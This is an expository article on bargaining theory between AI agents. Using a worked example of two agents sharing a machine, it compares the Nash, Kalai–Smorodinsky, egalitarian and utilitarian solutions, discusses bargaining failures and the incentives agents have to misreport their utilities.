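# Bargaining theory and bargaining failure between AI agents

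## What is a bargaining problem, and what counts as failing at it?

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms, and why they sometimes fail to. Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that the players in a bargaining situation all want to cooperate, but on different terms. Examples include a buyer and a seller haggling over a price, a union and an employer, and two governments drawing up a trade treaty. A player can be a person, a firm, a country or a computer program.

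The modern theory begins with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash described a dispute only by what each possible outcome is worth to each side, which let him plot the outcomes as points on a graph. He also assumed idealised bargainers who are highly rational and equally skilled, and who know each other's preferences completely.

### Twelve hours on a shared machine

Suppose two agents, A and B, have a machine available for 12 hours, and neither may use it without the other's consent. A gains 1 from each hour it gets. B gains 3 from each of its first eight hours and nothing after that, because its job is then complete. If they never agree, the machine sits idle and both get 0.

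These gains are utilities, numbers that express how much an agent prefers an outcome, including a risky one. Nash took the idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* derives such numbers from choices between gambles. If B is indifferent between four hours for certain and a coin toss between eight hours and none, then B's utility for four hours must be halfway between its utilities for none and eight, as 12 is between 0 and 24 here. Such choices fix only the relative spacing of the numbers, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying all of B's numbers by ten, or adding five to each, would not change B's choices. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that an hour matters three times as much to B as to A.

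The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that some agreement could give the agents. Six hours each gives A a utility of 6 and B a utility of 18, written (6, 18). Plotting every possible division, including those that leave some hours idle, fills in a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (0, 24), (4, 24) and (12, 0). Agreements to toss a coin or draw lots also count, and their utilities are averages of the utilities of the possible results.

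The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the agents get if they never agree, here (0, 0). It need not be zero, or even bad. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating its entry to the European Union. If the talks fail, the country stays outside and keeps its old tariff. He also notes that a deal needs everyone's consent, so any one party can cause disagreement alone. No rational agent will therefore accept less than its disagreement utility.

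The surplus is the agents' combined gain from a deal, compared with disagreement. Adding the two gains makes sense only if they share a unit. If A and B both measure their gains in dollars, the surplus is $28 when A takes four hours and $12 when A takes all of them, so in this example the surplus depends on how the agents divide the hours.

| Hours to A | Hours to B | A's gain | B's gain | Sum, if both count in dollars |
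|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The top row is wasteful because B has ten hours and can use only eight, so B could give two to A and lose nothing. Once A has four hours, each further hour for A lowers B's utility by 3. The Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of agreements that nobody can improve for one agent without making another worse off. In this example, it consists of the divisions in which A gets between 4 and 12 hours and B gets the rest. If A gets x hours in that range, A's utility is x and B's is 36 − 3x.

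A and B agree that they should be somewhere on that line but disagree about where. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for every bargaining problem. Nash proposed one, and others have proposed rivals. Kıbrıs says such a rule can be read as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as advice of the sort an arbitrator might give. Either way, the rule uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point, so two negotiations with the same graph must get the same answer even if they are physically very different. Some critics think this throws away too much information. "Give each agent half the hours" is not a bargaining solution in this sense, because the graph shows utilities, not hours.

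The other approach is to specify the steps of the negotiation and look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Suppose A and B each secretly write down the number of hours they demand. If the demands add up to 12 or less, each gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Six and six is an equilibrium, because an agent that asked for more would get nothing and one that asked for less would get fewer hours. Seven and five is another. Both demanding all 12 hours is also an equilibrium, even though both get nothing, because neither can do better by changing only its own demand when the other's already takes all the machine's time.

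### Two neighbouring problems

People often lump bargaining together with other kinds of cooperation, and the differences affect what would count as a remedy.

In a pure coordination problem, the agents have the same interests. Suppose A and B must log in at the same hour to run a joint job and do not care which hour. They can still fail by guessing different hours, but one message would fix that. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most research on multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several programs together by trial, error and reward) had concentrated on settings like this, where the agents share a goal. A message helps less when A and B are dividing the machine's hours, because they still have a conflict after A tells B that it wants nine hours and B understands.

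The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a conflict between individual and common interests. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Baumann gives, each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator receives 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Both players know which outcome is the cooperative one, and the difficulty is that each is tempted to defect.

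In the machine example, it is unclear whether A is defecting if it holds out for nine hours, or B if it insists on eight. Baumann points out that when agents can share a surplus in many ways, it is no longer obvious what "cooperate" and "defect" mean. One would first need a view about the right division, which is what A and B are arguing over. The two problems can also follow one another. A and B face a bargaining problem when they choose how to divide the hours. Once they have agreed on six each, both may be tempted to run over their slot, and keeping the agreement then looks much like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

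### Four ways to fail

A bargaining failure is an outcome that every agent likes less than some other feasible outcome. An unequal deal is not in itself a failure. If A gets four hours and B gets eight, A may think this unfair, but B would refuse every alternative that A prefers. A negotiation that ends without a deal is not always a failure either. If a seller won't accept less than $6,000 for a car and the buyer values it at $5,000, they are right not to trade, because no price would suit both.

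The clearest failure is impasse, where talks end without a deal even though one was available. A and B get 0 each, whereas six hours each would have given them 6 and 18. *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from the economics textbook CORE Econ, gives the example of two friends who could in principle leave a $100 note on the ground because they cannot agree on how to split it.

Costly delay ends in a deal, but a late one. Suppose A and B argue for four hours while the machine stands idle, then split the remaining eight hours equally. They get (4, 12), and both would have preferred six hours each at the start. Work can sometimes continue during a delay. Cramton and Tracy (1992) point out that in American labour negotiations the two sides often let the old contract expire and keep negotiating without a strike, while staff work at the old wage. This is called a holdout.

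A deal below the frontier is harder to notice, because both sides still gain. Suppose A and B toss a coin for the whole machine. This seems fair and beats disagreement, since A has an even chance of 12 and B an even chance of 24, which makes (6, 12) on average. But if B wins, four hours go unused. Giving A seven hours and B five would guarantee them (7, 15). The same mistake is possible in Nash's own example, where Bill and Jack own a few household goods and have no money. If Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3, and they might well stop there. If Bill also gave up his whip, ball and bat, and Jack his toy and knife, their gains would rise to 12 and 5.

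In a fight, an agent tries to seize what it wants or to hurt the other side, rather than just withholding its consent. Nash's 1950 paper excluded fights by considering only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without permission. Suppose instead that A and B fight for control of the machine, with even chances of winning, and that the fight uses up three hours. The winner gets the other nine. On average that is worth 4.5 to A and 12 to B (who can use only eight of the nine), and six hours each would have been better for both. The winner may well be satisfied afterwards, since it does better than it would have done with six hours, but the fight still counts as a failure because, before it began, both sides' prospects were worse than an even split. Fights can also leave both sides below the disagreement point, as when they break the machine and each has to pay for repairs.

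### The puzzle about strikes

Labour disputes raised the question of why bargaining fails, since a strike costs both sides money and usually ends in an agreement they could have reached before it began.

Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, worked out what a union can win by threatening to strike. The highest wage an employer would pay to avoid a strike rises with the length of the strike. The time workers would stay out rather than accept less than a given wage gets shorter as that wage rises. Plotted on one graph, these two curves cross at the highest wage a skilful negotiator can extract. If the union asks for more, the employer refuses because it expects the workers to give up before the strike has lasted long enough to make conceding worthwhile.

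Striking does not usually improve on that wage. The employer will pay only to avoid the rest of the strike, because it cannot recover the weeks already lost. A union that has been out for two weeks is also less able to last five more than it was to last five at the start. So the wage on offer tends to fall as the strike goes on. Hicks concluded that most strikes come from "faulty negotiation", in which the two sides hold different estimates of how long the workers will last. He allowed for exceptions, since employers may stop taking the threat seriously if a union never strikes, and union leaders who have secured the best available terms may be unable to convince their members that they have.

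The economist John Kennan later argued that if a theory predicted when a strike would occur and how it would end, the parties could agree to that ending in advance and avoid the strike, which would make the prediction false (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?*, 2007). Economists call this kind of unexplained delay the "Hicks paradox" (Fershtman, Safra and Vincent, *Delayed Agreements and Nonexpected Utility*, 1991).

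If A and B both foresee that four hours of argument will end with each getting four hours on the machine, they expect payoffs of (4, 12). Any immediate division that gives A more than four hours and less than eight is better for both of them. For example, they could each take the four hours they expect and share the four hours they save by not arguing. How to share those four hours is itself a small bargaining problem, with (4, 12) as its disagreement point.

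In theory, rational agents can end up in costly disputes even when they are fully informed. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* describes a model in which a firm and a union exchange wage offers and the union decides each period whether to strike. Both are fully rational and fully informed, yet in some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before the two sides settle. These equilibria are subgame-perfect, meaning that each side's strategy remains its best reply at every later stage, so none of them depends on an empty threat. The paper extends the lesson to tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general. The model does not show that such disputes are likely.

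Other explanations drop one of the idealisations. Kennan credits Hicks with two of them. One is that a union wants to keep a reputation for toughness. The other is private information, meaning that one side knows something relevant that the other does not, such as how profitable the firm is. Marginal Revolution offers a third as a guess about the General Motors strike of 2007. The workers may have committed in advance to holding out, which wins a larger share when it works but can destroy the deal when it does not.

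Which explanation is right matters more once software does the bargaining. A program may negotiate on behalf of a person, who bears the consequences of an impasse without having seen the talks. Or it may pursue goals of its own, as A and B do here. Baumann expected artificial agents to become widespread and to have conflicts of interest with one another and with humans. He warned that escalation between them could be a serious security risk in safety-critical systems. If failures come mainly from ignorance and haste, as Hicks thought, then programs that exchange information quickly and don't act out of anger might avoid most of them. If failures come from reputations, binding commitments or equilibria like those in the strike model, it is much less clear that better reasoning would help.

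## Why did Nash single out one division?

A and B can divide the machine's hours without waste in any way that gives A between 4 and 12 of them. Nash wanted a theory for choosing among such divisions. He observed that von Neumann and Morgenstern had covered two-person bargaining in their book but had not tried to work out what the chance to bargain was worth to each player, except where one player's gain is the other's loss. His answer is a pair of utilities, one for each side, that the two could rationally expect.

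Nash reached this answer in his 1950 paper by writing down properties, called axioms, that seem reasonable for a bargaining solution, then finding every rule that has them all (Osborne 2018, *Microeconomic Theory II*). Exactly one rule satisfies Nash's axioms. He did not model any offers or threats.

### The four axioms

Pareto optimality requires the rule to pick an agreement on the Pareto frontier. This excludes giving each side five hours and leaving two idle, as well as tossing a coin for the whole machine, but it does not favour one division on the frontier over another.

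Symmetry requires the rule to give both agents the same gain if the graph looks the same after they swap places. Nash meant this to express equal bargaining skill. Suppose that B could use all 12 hours, and that we counted its gain as 1 per hour instead of 3. The graph would then look the same after a swap, so symmetry would rule out a division of seven and five hours. Symmetry does not apply directly to the actual example, because B has no use for more than eight hours.

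Independence of scale means that the agreement must not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of each agent's utility. Nash built this into his account of utility, and later writers usually list it as a separate axiom. It excludes the rule of making the two utilities equal. If B gains 3 per hour, that rule gives A nine hours and B three, so each has a utility of 9. If we divide B's utilities by three, the rule gives each agent six hours, although nothing about B has changed. Maximising the sum of the utilities has the same defect. It gives A four hours in the original units, but all 12 if we count B's gain as half a unit per hour.

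Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to pick the same agreement after other possible agreements are removed, as long as the chosen one is still available and the disagreement point hasn't changed. For example, if a rule gives each agent six hours when B can use all 12, it must still give each agent six when B can use only eight.

### The largest product

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the agreement that maximises

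(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u_A and u_B are the agents' utilities from the agreement and d_A and d_B are their utilities at the disagreement point. This rule is the Nash bargaining solution.

In the machine example, disagreement gives both agents 0. If A gets x hours, the product of their utilities is therefore x × 3(12 − x), or 36x − 3x². This is 96 when A gets four hours, 105 at five, 108 at six and 105 at seven. It is largest at x = 6, so each agent gets six hours and the utilities are (6, 18). If we multiplied B's utilities by ten, every product would be ten times larger, and the largest would still be at six hours.

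In Nash's example of two barterers, the deal with the largest product of gains gives Bill 12 and Jack 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept his ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56.

The answer changes if the two sides can pay each other, because they can then choose the size of the surplus and its division separately. Nash showed that bargainers for whom each extra dollar is worth roughly the same, however many they have, should choose the deal with the largest total profit and then use a payment to equalise their profits. If A and B both count their gains in dollars, they should give A four hours and B eight, for a total gain of $28. B then pays A $10, and each ends up with $14.

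### How the proof works

The proof needs the feasible set to be convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Lotteries guarantee this, since a coin toss between two agreements produces the point halfway between them. The lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026) use convexity to show that only one agreement has the largest product. If two agreements tie, a coin toss between them has a larger product than either. For example, giving A four hours and giving A eight hours both have a product of 96, but a coin toss between them is worth (6, 18), with a product of 108.

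We can now change the units so that the winning agreement becomes (1, 1). In the machine example, we divide A's utilities by 6 and B's by 18. Because of independence of scale, this does not change how the hours are divided. In the new units, the two utilities add up to 2 everywhere on the frontier.

In any convex problem rescaled like this, no feasible point has coordinates that add up to more than 2. If one did, every point on the straight line between it and (1, 1) would also be feasible. A short enough move from (1, 1) along that line would raise the product as well as the sum, which is impossible because (1, 1) already has the largest product.

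The next step is to enclose the feasible set in a larger, symmetric set with an edge on the line where the utilities add up to 2. Nash drew a square, but for the machine, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) works just as well. This triangle is also the feasible set that A and B would have if B could use all 12 hours. In this larger set, symmetry requires equal utilities, and Pareto optimality requires the best equal pair, which is (1, 1).

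Finally, we remove the extra alternatives, in which B benefits from more than eight hours. The point (1, 1) is still available, so it remains the answer by independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the original units, it is (6, 18).

That shows that no rule except the product rule can satisfy the axioms, and the product rule does satisfy them. If an agreement has the largest product of gains, no other agreement is better for both sides, and it still has the largest product after other options are removed. Changing the units of either side's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. In a symmetric problem, both sides gain equally, because an agreement with unequal gains would tie with its mirror image, and convexity rules out ties.

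### What happens without lotteries

Suppose the machine runs in two fixed shifts, one of eight hours and one of four. Each agent must take one shift, and they refuse to draw lots. The only possible agreements are (4, 24) and (8, 12). Both have a product of 96, so the rule no longer gives a single answer.

The axioms also conflict with each other. If we count B's gain as 1 per hour, the options are (4, 8) and (8, 4), which are mirror images. Under symmetry, both sides must then gain equally, but the only outcome with equal gains is no deal, which violates Pareto optimality.

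In *Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, Serrano and Shimomura argue for a theory that covers such cases because lotteries are sometimes inappropriate and some agents may not value them in the way Nash's utility theory assumes. They add that Nash's enclosing step does not help in these cases, and they describe several repairs. One accepts every agreement that ties for the largest product. Others also accept points where the product is at a local peak or trough along the frontier. With either kind of repair, A and B would still have to settle who gets the long shift.

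### Balancing the risk of breakdown

The product has an interpretation in terms of percentages. Serrano and Shimomura note that at Nash's solution, a 1% gain for one side means a 1% loss for the other. At six hours each, 1% more for A is 0.06 of an hour, which reduces B's 18 by 0.18, or 1%. If A had only four hours, 1% more for A would reduce B's amount by just half a percent.

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had reached the same balance in 1930 by considering how much risk of a breakdown each side would accept rather than give in. Harsanyi (1956) connected Zeuthen's theory to Nash's in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. Bishop (1964) recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* that Harsanyi restated Zeuthen's account in modern utility terms and showed that it leads to the agreement with the largest product.

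Suppose A demands nine hours, which would give (9, 9), and B demands eight, which would give (4, 24). A can accept B's proposal and get 4 for certain, or hold out for 9 and risk getting nothing. Holding out is worthwhile for A if the chance of breakdown is below (9 − 4)/9, or about 56%. For B the limit is (24 − 9)/24, or 62.5%. A is less willing to risk a breakdown, so in Zeuthen's theory A makes the next concession. If A comes down to seven hours, its limit falls to about 43% and B's falls to 37.5%, so B concedes next.

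The link with Nash is algebraic, since A's limit is lower than B's exactly when A's proposal has the smaller product. Here the first two proposals have products of 81 and 96, and A's concession raises its product to 105. The side whose proposal has the smaller product must concede, so the products rise until the proposals meet at six hours each.

The procedure appeals to designers of software negotiators because it specifies who should concede and by how much. In *Bilateral Negotiation*, Endriss (2006) presents it to students of multi-agent systems as a strategy for artificial agents. He cautions that an agent has to know its opponent's utility function to make a concession, which is not always a suitable assumption. Both agents also have to follow the procedure. If B kept demanding eight hours after A had come down to seven, A would wait for B to move, and the talks would end in impasse.

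The theory is weaker as a description of haggling. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that its bargainers ignore earlier offers and think only about total capitulation. If B has just given up an hour, A might reasonably expect it to give up another, but Zeuthen's A only compares holding out with accepting everything B now demands.

### Unequal weights

Bargainers are not always equally skilled or equally strong. Without the symmetry axiom, one can give their gains different weights and maximise

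(u_A − d_A)^w × (u_B − d_B)^(1 − w),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Equal weights of one half bring back the original solution. In the machine example, A gets 12w hours, provided that this leaves B with no more than it can use. A weight of two thirds gives A eight hours. A weight of one quarter would point to three hours, but B has no use for a ninth, so A gets four. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, derive the whole family from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they call Nash's crucial axiom, and a further condition.

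Economists usually interpret the weights as bargaining power. This is informative only if something other than the deal determines them. Any division that gives A more than four hours and less than 12 maximises the weighted product for some w, so an economist who sees A get nine hours can always say that A's weight was three quarters.

### Do unused options matter?

Critics of Nash have mostly objected to independence of irrelevant alternatives. The solution gives A and B six hours each whether B can use all 12 hours, only eight, or only six. In the last case, B gets everything it could want from the machine, while A gets half of what it could have had. A might well say that B should share some of the sacrifice.

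Nash defended the axiom by imagining that the two sides place the restriction on themselves. If they would agree on six hours each when B can use all 12, they should also be willing to agree merely to rule out any deal that gives B more than eight hours' worth of benefit, since they would not choose one anyway. That agreement leaves them with the smaller problem, which should therefore have the same answer. The argument is persuasive if the excluded deals did not affect whether six hours each seemed fair. But A objects that an equal split seemed fair because both agents could use the whole machine, and B no longer can.

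Nash gave a different defence in 1953, when he wrote that there should be no "action at a distance". His idea is that bargainers who are close to a deal compare it with nearby alternatives. If A and B are considering six hours each, they can argue about moving the boundary by ten minutes, and whether B could have used a ninth hour doesn't affect that argument. Serrano and Shimomura point out that this reasoning supports a stronger condition than Nash's axiom, under which the answer depends only on the disagreement point and the slope of the frontier at the chosen agreement. The argument is weaker if bargainers judge an offer by how far it falls short of the best they could have hoped for, because distant options then affect how they see nearby ones.

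One can also derive Nash's solution without the disputed axiom. Serrano and Shimomura credit this result to Lensberg, who used a condition called consistency. Suppose a court divides something among three agents, and one of them accepts its share. The other two ask the court to reconsider their shares, with the third agent's share held fixed. A consistent court gives them the same shares as before. Someone who rejects Nash's solution must therefore also reject consistency or one of the other axioms.

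Nash's division can also be defended without assuming that anyone finds the axioms fair. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* derives it both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation in which each player looks after its own interests. Later models of alternating offers also lead to his division under some conditions. If self-interested agents would reach that division anyway, A's complaint may be reasonable without getting it any extra hours. The axiom is still open to dispute as a standard for an arbitrator, though, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with a monotonicity condition that takes into account the best each side could hope for.

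## What do the rival solutions recommend, and can utilities be compared?

Nash's rule gives each agent six hours whether B can use the whole machine or only eight hours of it. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticised this kind of result in 1957. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) summarises their argument that if some options disappear and those that remain favour one agent, the choice should move in that agent's favour. On this view, A should get more than six hours if B can use only eight.

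### Equal shares of the best outcome

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that does respond to such changes. It gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible:

(u_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B),

where m_A and m_B are the highest utilities each agent could get from a deal that the other would still accept. For the machine, these are 12 and 24. If A gets x hours, the rule requires x/12 = (36 − 3x)/24, so x = 7.2. The utilities are (7.2, 14.4), which is 60% of the best outcome for each.

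Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not lose when new agreements become possible, as long as the other agent's best outcome stays the same. If B becomes able to use all 12 hours, A's best outcome is still 12, so B must not lose. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives each agent six hours, where before A had 7.2, and B's utility rises from 14.4 to 18. Nash's rule gives the same division as before.

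An unchanged outcome is consistent with the axiom, but Nash's rule violates it in other cases. Suppose an upgrade to B's software makes its first four hours worth 4 each and its next four worth 2 each. Eight hours are still worth 24, but any smaller number is worth more than before. The product of gains is now largest when A gets eight hours and B gets four, at 8 × 16 = 128, so the upgrade reduces B's gain from 18 to 16. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks this division after the upgrade, but under that rule A's gain rises from 7.2 to 8 and B's from 14.4 to 16.

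Kıbrıs gives a short proof that, for two agents, no other rule combines this axiom with Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of scale. The proof fits a smaller figure inside the feasible set, whereas Nash's enclosed the set in a larger one. We first rescale so that each agent's best outcome is 1, which puts the agreement at (0.6, 0.6). We then discard options until the remaining set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1). This set is symmetric, so the rule must pick (0.6, 0.6). Restoring the discarded options does not change either agent's best outcome, so by the axiom neither agent may end up worse off. No other feasible agreement gives both agents at least 0.6, so the rule must still pick (0.6, 0.6).

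People usually defend the rule as fairer than Nash's. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the idea as making someone with better options better off, though its author thinks Nash's rule better suits the kind of cooperation the paper studies. A could object that some of those better options shouldn't count. When B becomes able to use all 12 hours, A loses 1.2 hours so that B can have six, even though B could already have used six before the change.

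The rule can also be wasteful with more than two agents, as Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) point out in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*. Suppose A and B can both use all 12 hours, and C wants only the machine's disk, which the others don't need. A and B can each have half of their best outcome, so the rule gives C half of the disk and leaves the rest empty. Goel and Krishnaswamy add that with three or more agents, no rule is efficient, symmetric and monotonic.

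### Equal gains

The egalitarian rule gives both agents the same gain over disagreement, and makes that gain as large as possible:

u_A − d_A = u_B − d_B.

For the machine, x = 36 − 3x, so A gets nine hours, B gets three, and the utilities are (9, 9). In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) studied the wider family of rules that keep the gains in a fixed ratio. If B must gain three times as much as A, each gets six hours.

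The egalitarian rule satisfies strong monotonicity: no agent loses when new agreements become possible. A still gets nine hours if B can use all 12, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give A fewer. After the software upgrade, both utilities rise from 9 to 9.6. Strong monotonicity makes an agent less likely to resist an improvement that mostly helps the other side. Kıbrıs gives a proof that, for two agents, only the egalitarian rule combines strong monotonicity with symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality and independence of the zero point of each utility scale.

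The weak form excludes only agreements that could be improved for everyone at once. If we counted B's gain as a quarter of a unit per hour, B could never gain more than 2, so the rule would choose (2, 2). A would get two hours, B would get eight, and two hours would go unused. Giving A the spare hours would fix this, but the gains would no longer be equal.

The more serious objection is that equal gains mean something only if we can compare a unit of A's utility with a unit of B's. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, accept this and define equal compensation using utilities that someone has already compared. They also show that, given weak axioms, egalitarian rules are the only monotonic ones in a broader class of games.

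### The largest total

The utilitarian rule maximises u_A + u_B. For the machine, the sum is 36 − 2x, which is largest at x = 4. A gets four hours, B gets eight, and the utilities are (4, 24).

Kıbrıs notes that this rule ignores the disagreement point. If A could get 5 without a deal, the rule would still offer it 4, so A would refuse. We can fix this by considering only deals that both sides prefer to disagreement, but A would then get five hours and gain nothing from the deal.

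The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem by Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Consider an arbitrator who follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choices between gambles, as A and B do. The arbitrator is also indifferent between two options whenever A and B both are. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem says that the arbitrator must then rank options by a weighted sum,

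w_A u_A + w_B u_B.

The arbitrator's ranking can depend only on the two agents' utilities. A coin toss between two agreements gives A and B the average of their utilities from each, and the arbitrator must also value the toss at the average of its own values for the two agreements. Its valuation must therefore be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, because no other function always preserves averages. If the arbitrator also favours whatever both agents prefer, the weights can't be negative.

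The theorem does not fix the weights. With A's weight set at 1, moving an hour from B to A adds 1 to the sum and subtracts three times B's weight. A gets four hours if B's weight is above one third and all 12 if it is below. At exactly one third, every division on the frontier gives the same sum. An arbitrator who accepts the theorem still has to decide how much each agent's utility should count, which is most of what A and B disagree about.

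Harsanyi's conditions also exclude a preference for fair chances. Suppose an arbitrator must give a single indivisible object to either A or B. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both recommend tossing a coin. An arbitrator who meets Harsanyi's conditions values the toss at the average of its two results, and so can't prefer the toss to both. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, treats this as a reason to reject both rules. He adds that both would recommend using a randomising device that destroyed the object 99 times in 100 rather than giving it to A or B outright.

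Peitler thinks coin tosses appeal to us partly because people care about procedures, ties have to be broken, and arbitrators may be biased. Someone who thinks A and B each have a claim to a chance can still reject the argument, but the example shows that this claim needs a limit.

| Rule | Hours to A | Utilities (A, B) | Pareto optimal? | Independent of scale? | Ignores unused options? | Individually monotonic? | Strongly monotonic? |
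|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4 | (4, 24) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | 6 | (6, 18) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.2 | (7.2, 14.4) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | 9 | (9, 9) | Weakly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table covers two agents, and all four rules treat them alike in a symmetric problem, although the utilitarian rule may leave a tie. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves that Nash's rule is a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules that leans utilitarian. Here, it gives six hours, which is closer to the utilitarian rule's four than to the egalitarian rule's nine. A would prefer the egalitarian rule and B the utilitarian one, so they may argue about the rule instead of the hours.

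### Why utility has no natural unit

The egalitarian and utilitarian answers depend on the arbitrary unit we chose for B. If we count B's gain as 1 per hour instead of 3, A's egalitarian share drops from nine hours to six, and the utilitarian rule ranks all the divisions on the frontier equally. A still gets six hours under Nash's rule and 7.2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

B's choices determine only the relative spacing of its own utilities, so they cannot show which unit is right. No choice between gambles can show whether an hour matters more to A than to B, because each agent chooses only by its own preferences.

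Money would be a sensible common unit if the aim is to maximise total profit. However, willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a rich agent's minor convenience could count for more than a poor agent's urgent need. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparisons on grounds of common sense and practical use, and takes up the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using a just perceivable increment of happiness as the unit. This would require A and B to have feelings that someone could measure, so it would not help if their utilities only describe what they choose.

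### Setting the unit by a formula

Another approach is to give every agent's utility the same range. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) scales each agent's utilities so that its worst option has a value of 0 and its best a value of 1, and then adds them up. Dhillon and Mertens derive this rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for group decisions. Arrow required a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Their main change is to let the strength of preferences matter as well, and measuring that strength requires looking at other options.

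Peitler adapts the rule to bargaining by setting the utility of disagreement to 0. An hour is then worth 1/12 to A and 1/8 to B, so B gets the eight hours it can use and A gets four. The result no longer depends on the original units, but it is very sensitive to how many hours B can use. If B could use 11, each hour would still be worth more to B (1/11) than to A (1/12), so B would get 11 hours and A only one. The rule therefore favours the agent that needs fewer hours to be fully satisfied. If B could use all 12, the two agents would be alike, every division would tie, and the rule would give no guidance.

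We could instead scale each agent's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. An extreme option that B would love but nobody expects to choose can stretch B's range and make all of B's ordinary gains look small. Such an option has less effect on the variance if there are many other options.

However, the variance depends on which options we count and how much weight we give each one. If we count the 13 whole-hour divisions equally, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3.7 for A and 8.5 for B. Dividing by these figures makes an hour worth about 0.27 to A and 0.35 to B, so A gets four hours again. If we count only the nine divisions on the frontier, leaving out four that nobody would choose, an hour is worth the same to both agents and the rule is indifferent between all nine.

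### What each rule invites agents to misreport

So far we have assumed that everyone knows the utilities. If an arbitrator has to ask for them, each rule gives the agents a reason to lie.

Under the utilitarian rule, an agent that lies does best by exaggerating its gains. If A claims that an hour is worth 4 to it, it gets the whole machine. B can reply by claiming 5, and the claims can keep rising indefinitely. The egalitarian rule rewards understatement instead. If A claims to gain only half a unit per hour, equalising the reported gains gives it about 10.3 hours instead of nine.

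Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, an agent gains nothing by lying about the unit of its utility, but it can gain by misreporting its attitude to risk. In Kıbrıs's example, the country negotiating its entry to the European Union wants to keep a high tariff, on a scale from 0 to 1. The country is averse to risk, and its utility is the square root of the tariff. If it reports this truthfully, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets it at about 0.38. If it pretends that its utility equals the tariff, both rules set the tariff at 1/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives B a reason to exaggerate how long it could use the machine. B gets 4.8 hours if it reports its true limit of eight, and six if it claims that it could use all 12.

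Scaling by range stops an agent from gaining by exaggerating everything at once, but an agent can still gain by hiding some of what it wants. Suppose A claims it has no use for more than seven hours. Each hour then appears to be worth 1/7 to A, compared with 1/8 for B, so A gets seven hours instead of four. B can respond by claiming a limit of six and a half. They can keep undercutting each other until both claim six, when neither gains by going lower. B then gets two hours fewer than if both had told the truth. The same lie works when we scale by variance over the 13 divisions, because A's reported standard deviation falls to about 2.5 and each hour appears to be worth 0.40 to A.

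Peitler designed a procedure that makes inflated claims risky. Each agent proposes a division and states how good it would be for each agent, on a scale where disagreement is 0 and that agent's best outcome is 1. If the proposals differ, the one with the higher total stated value goes to a vote. Instead of accepting it, an agent may take a gamble. The probability that the agent gets its favourite outcome equals the value the proposal stated for it, and otherwise everyone gets the disagreement outcome.

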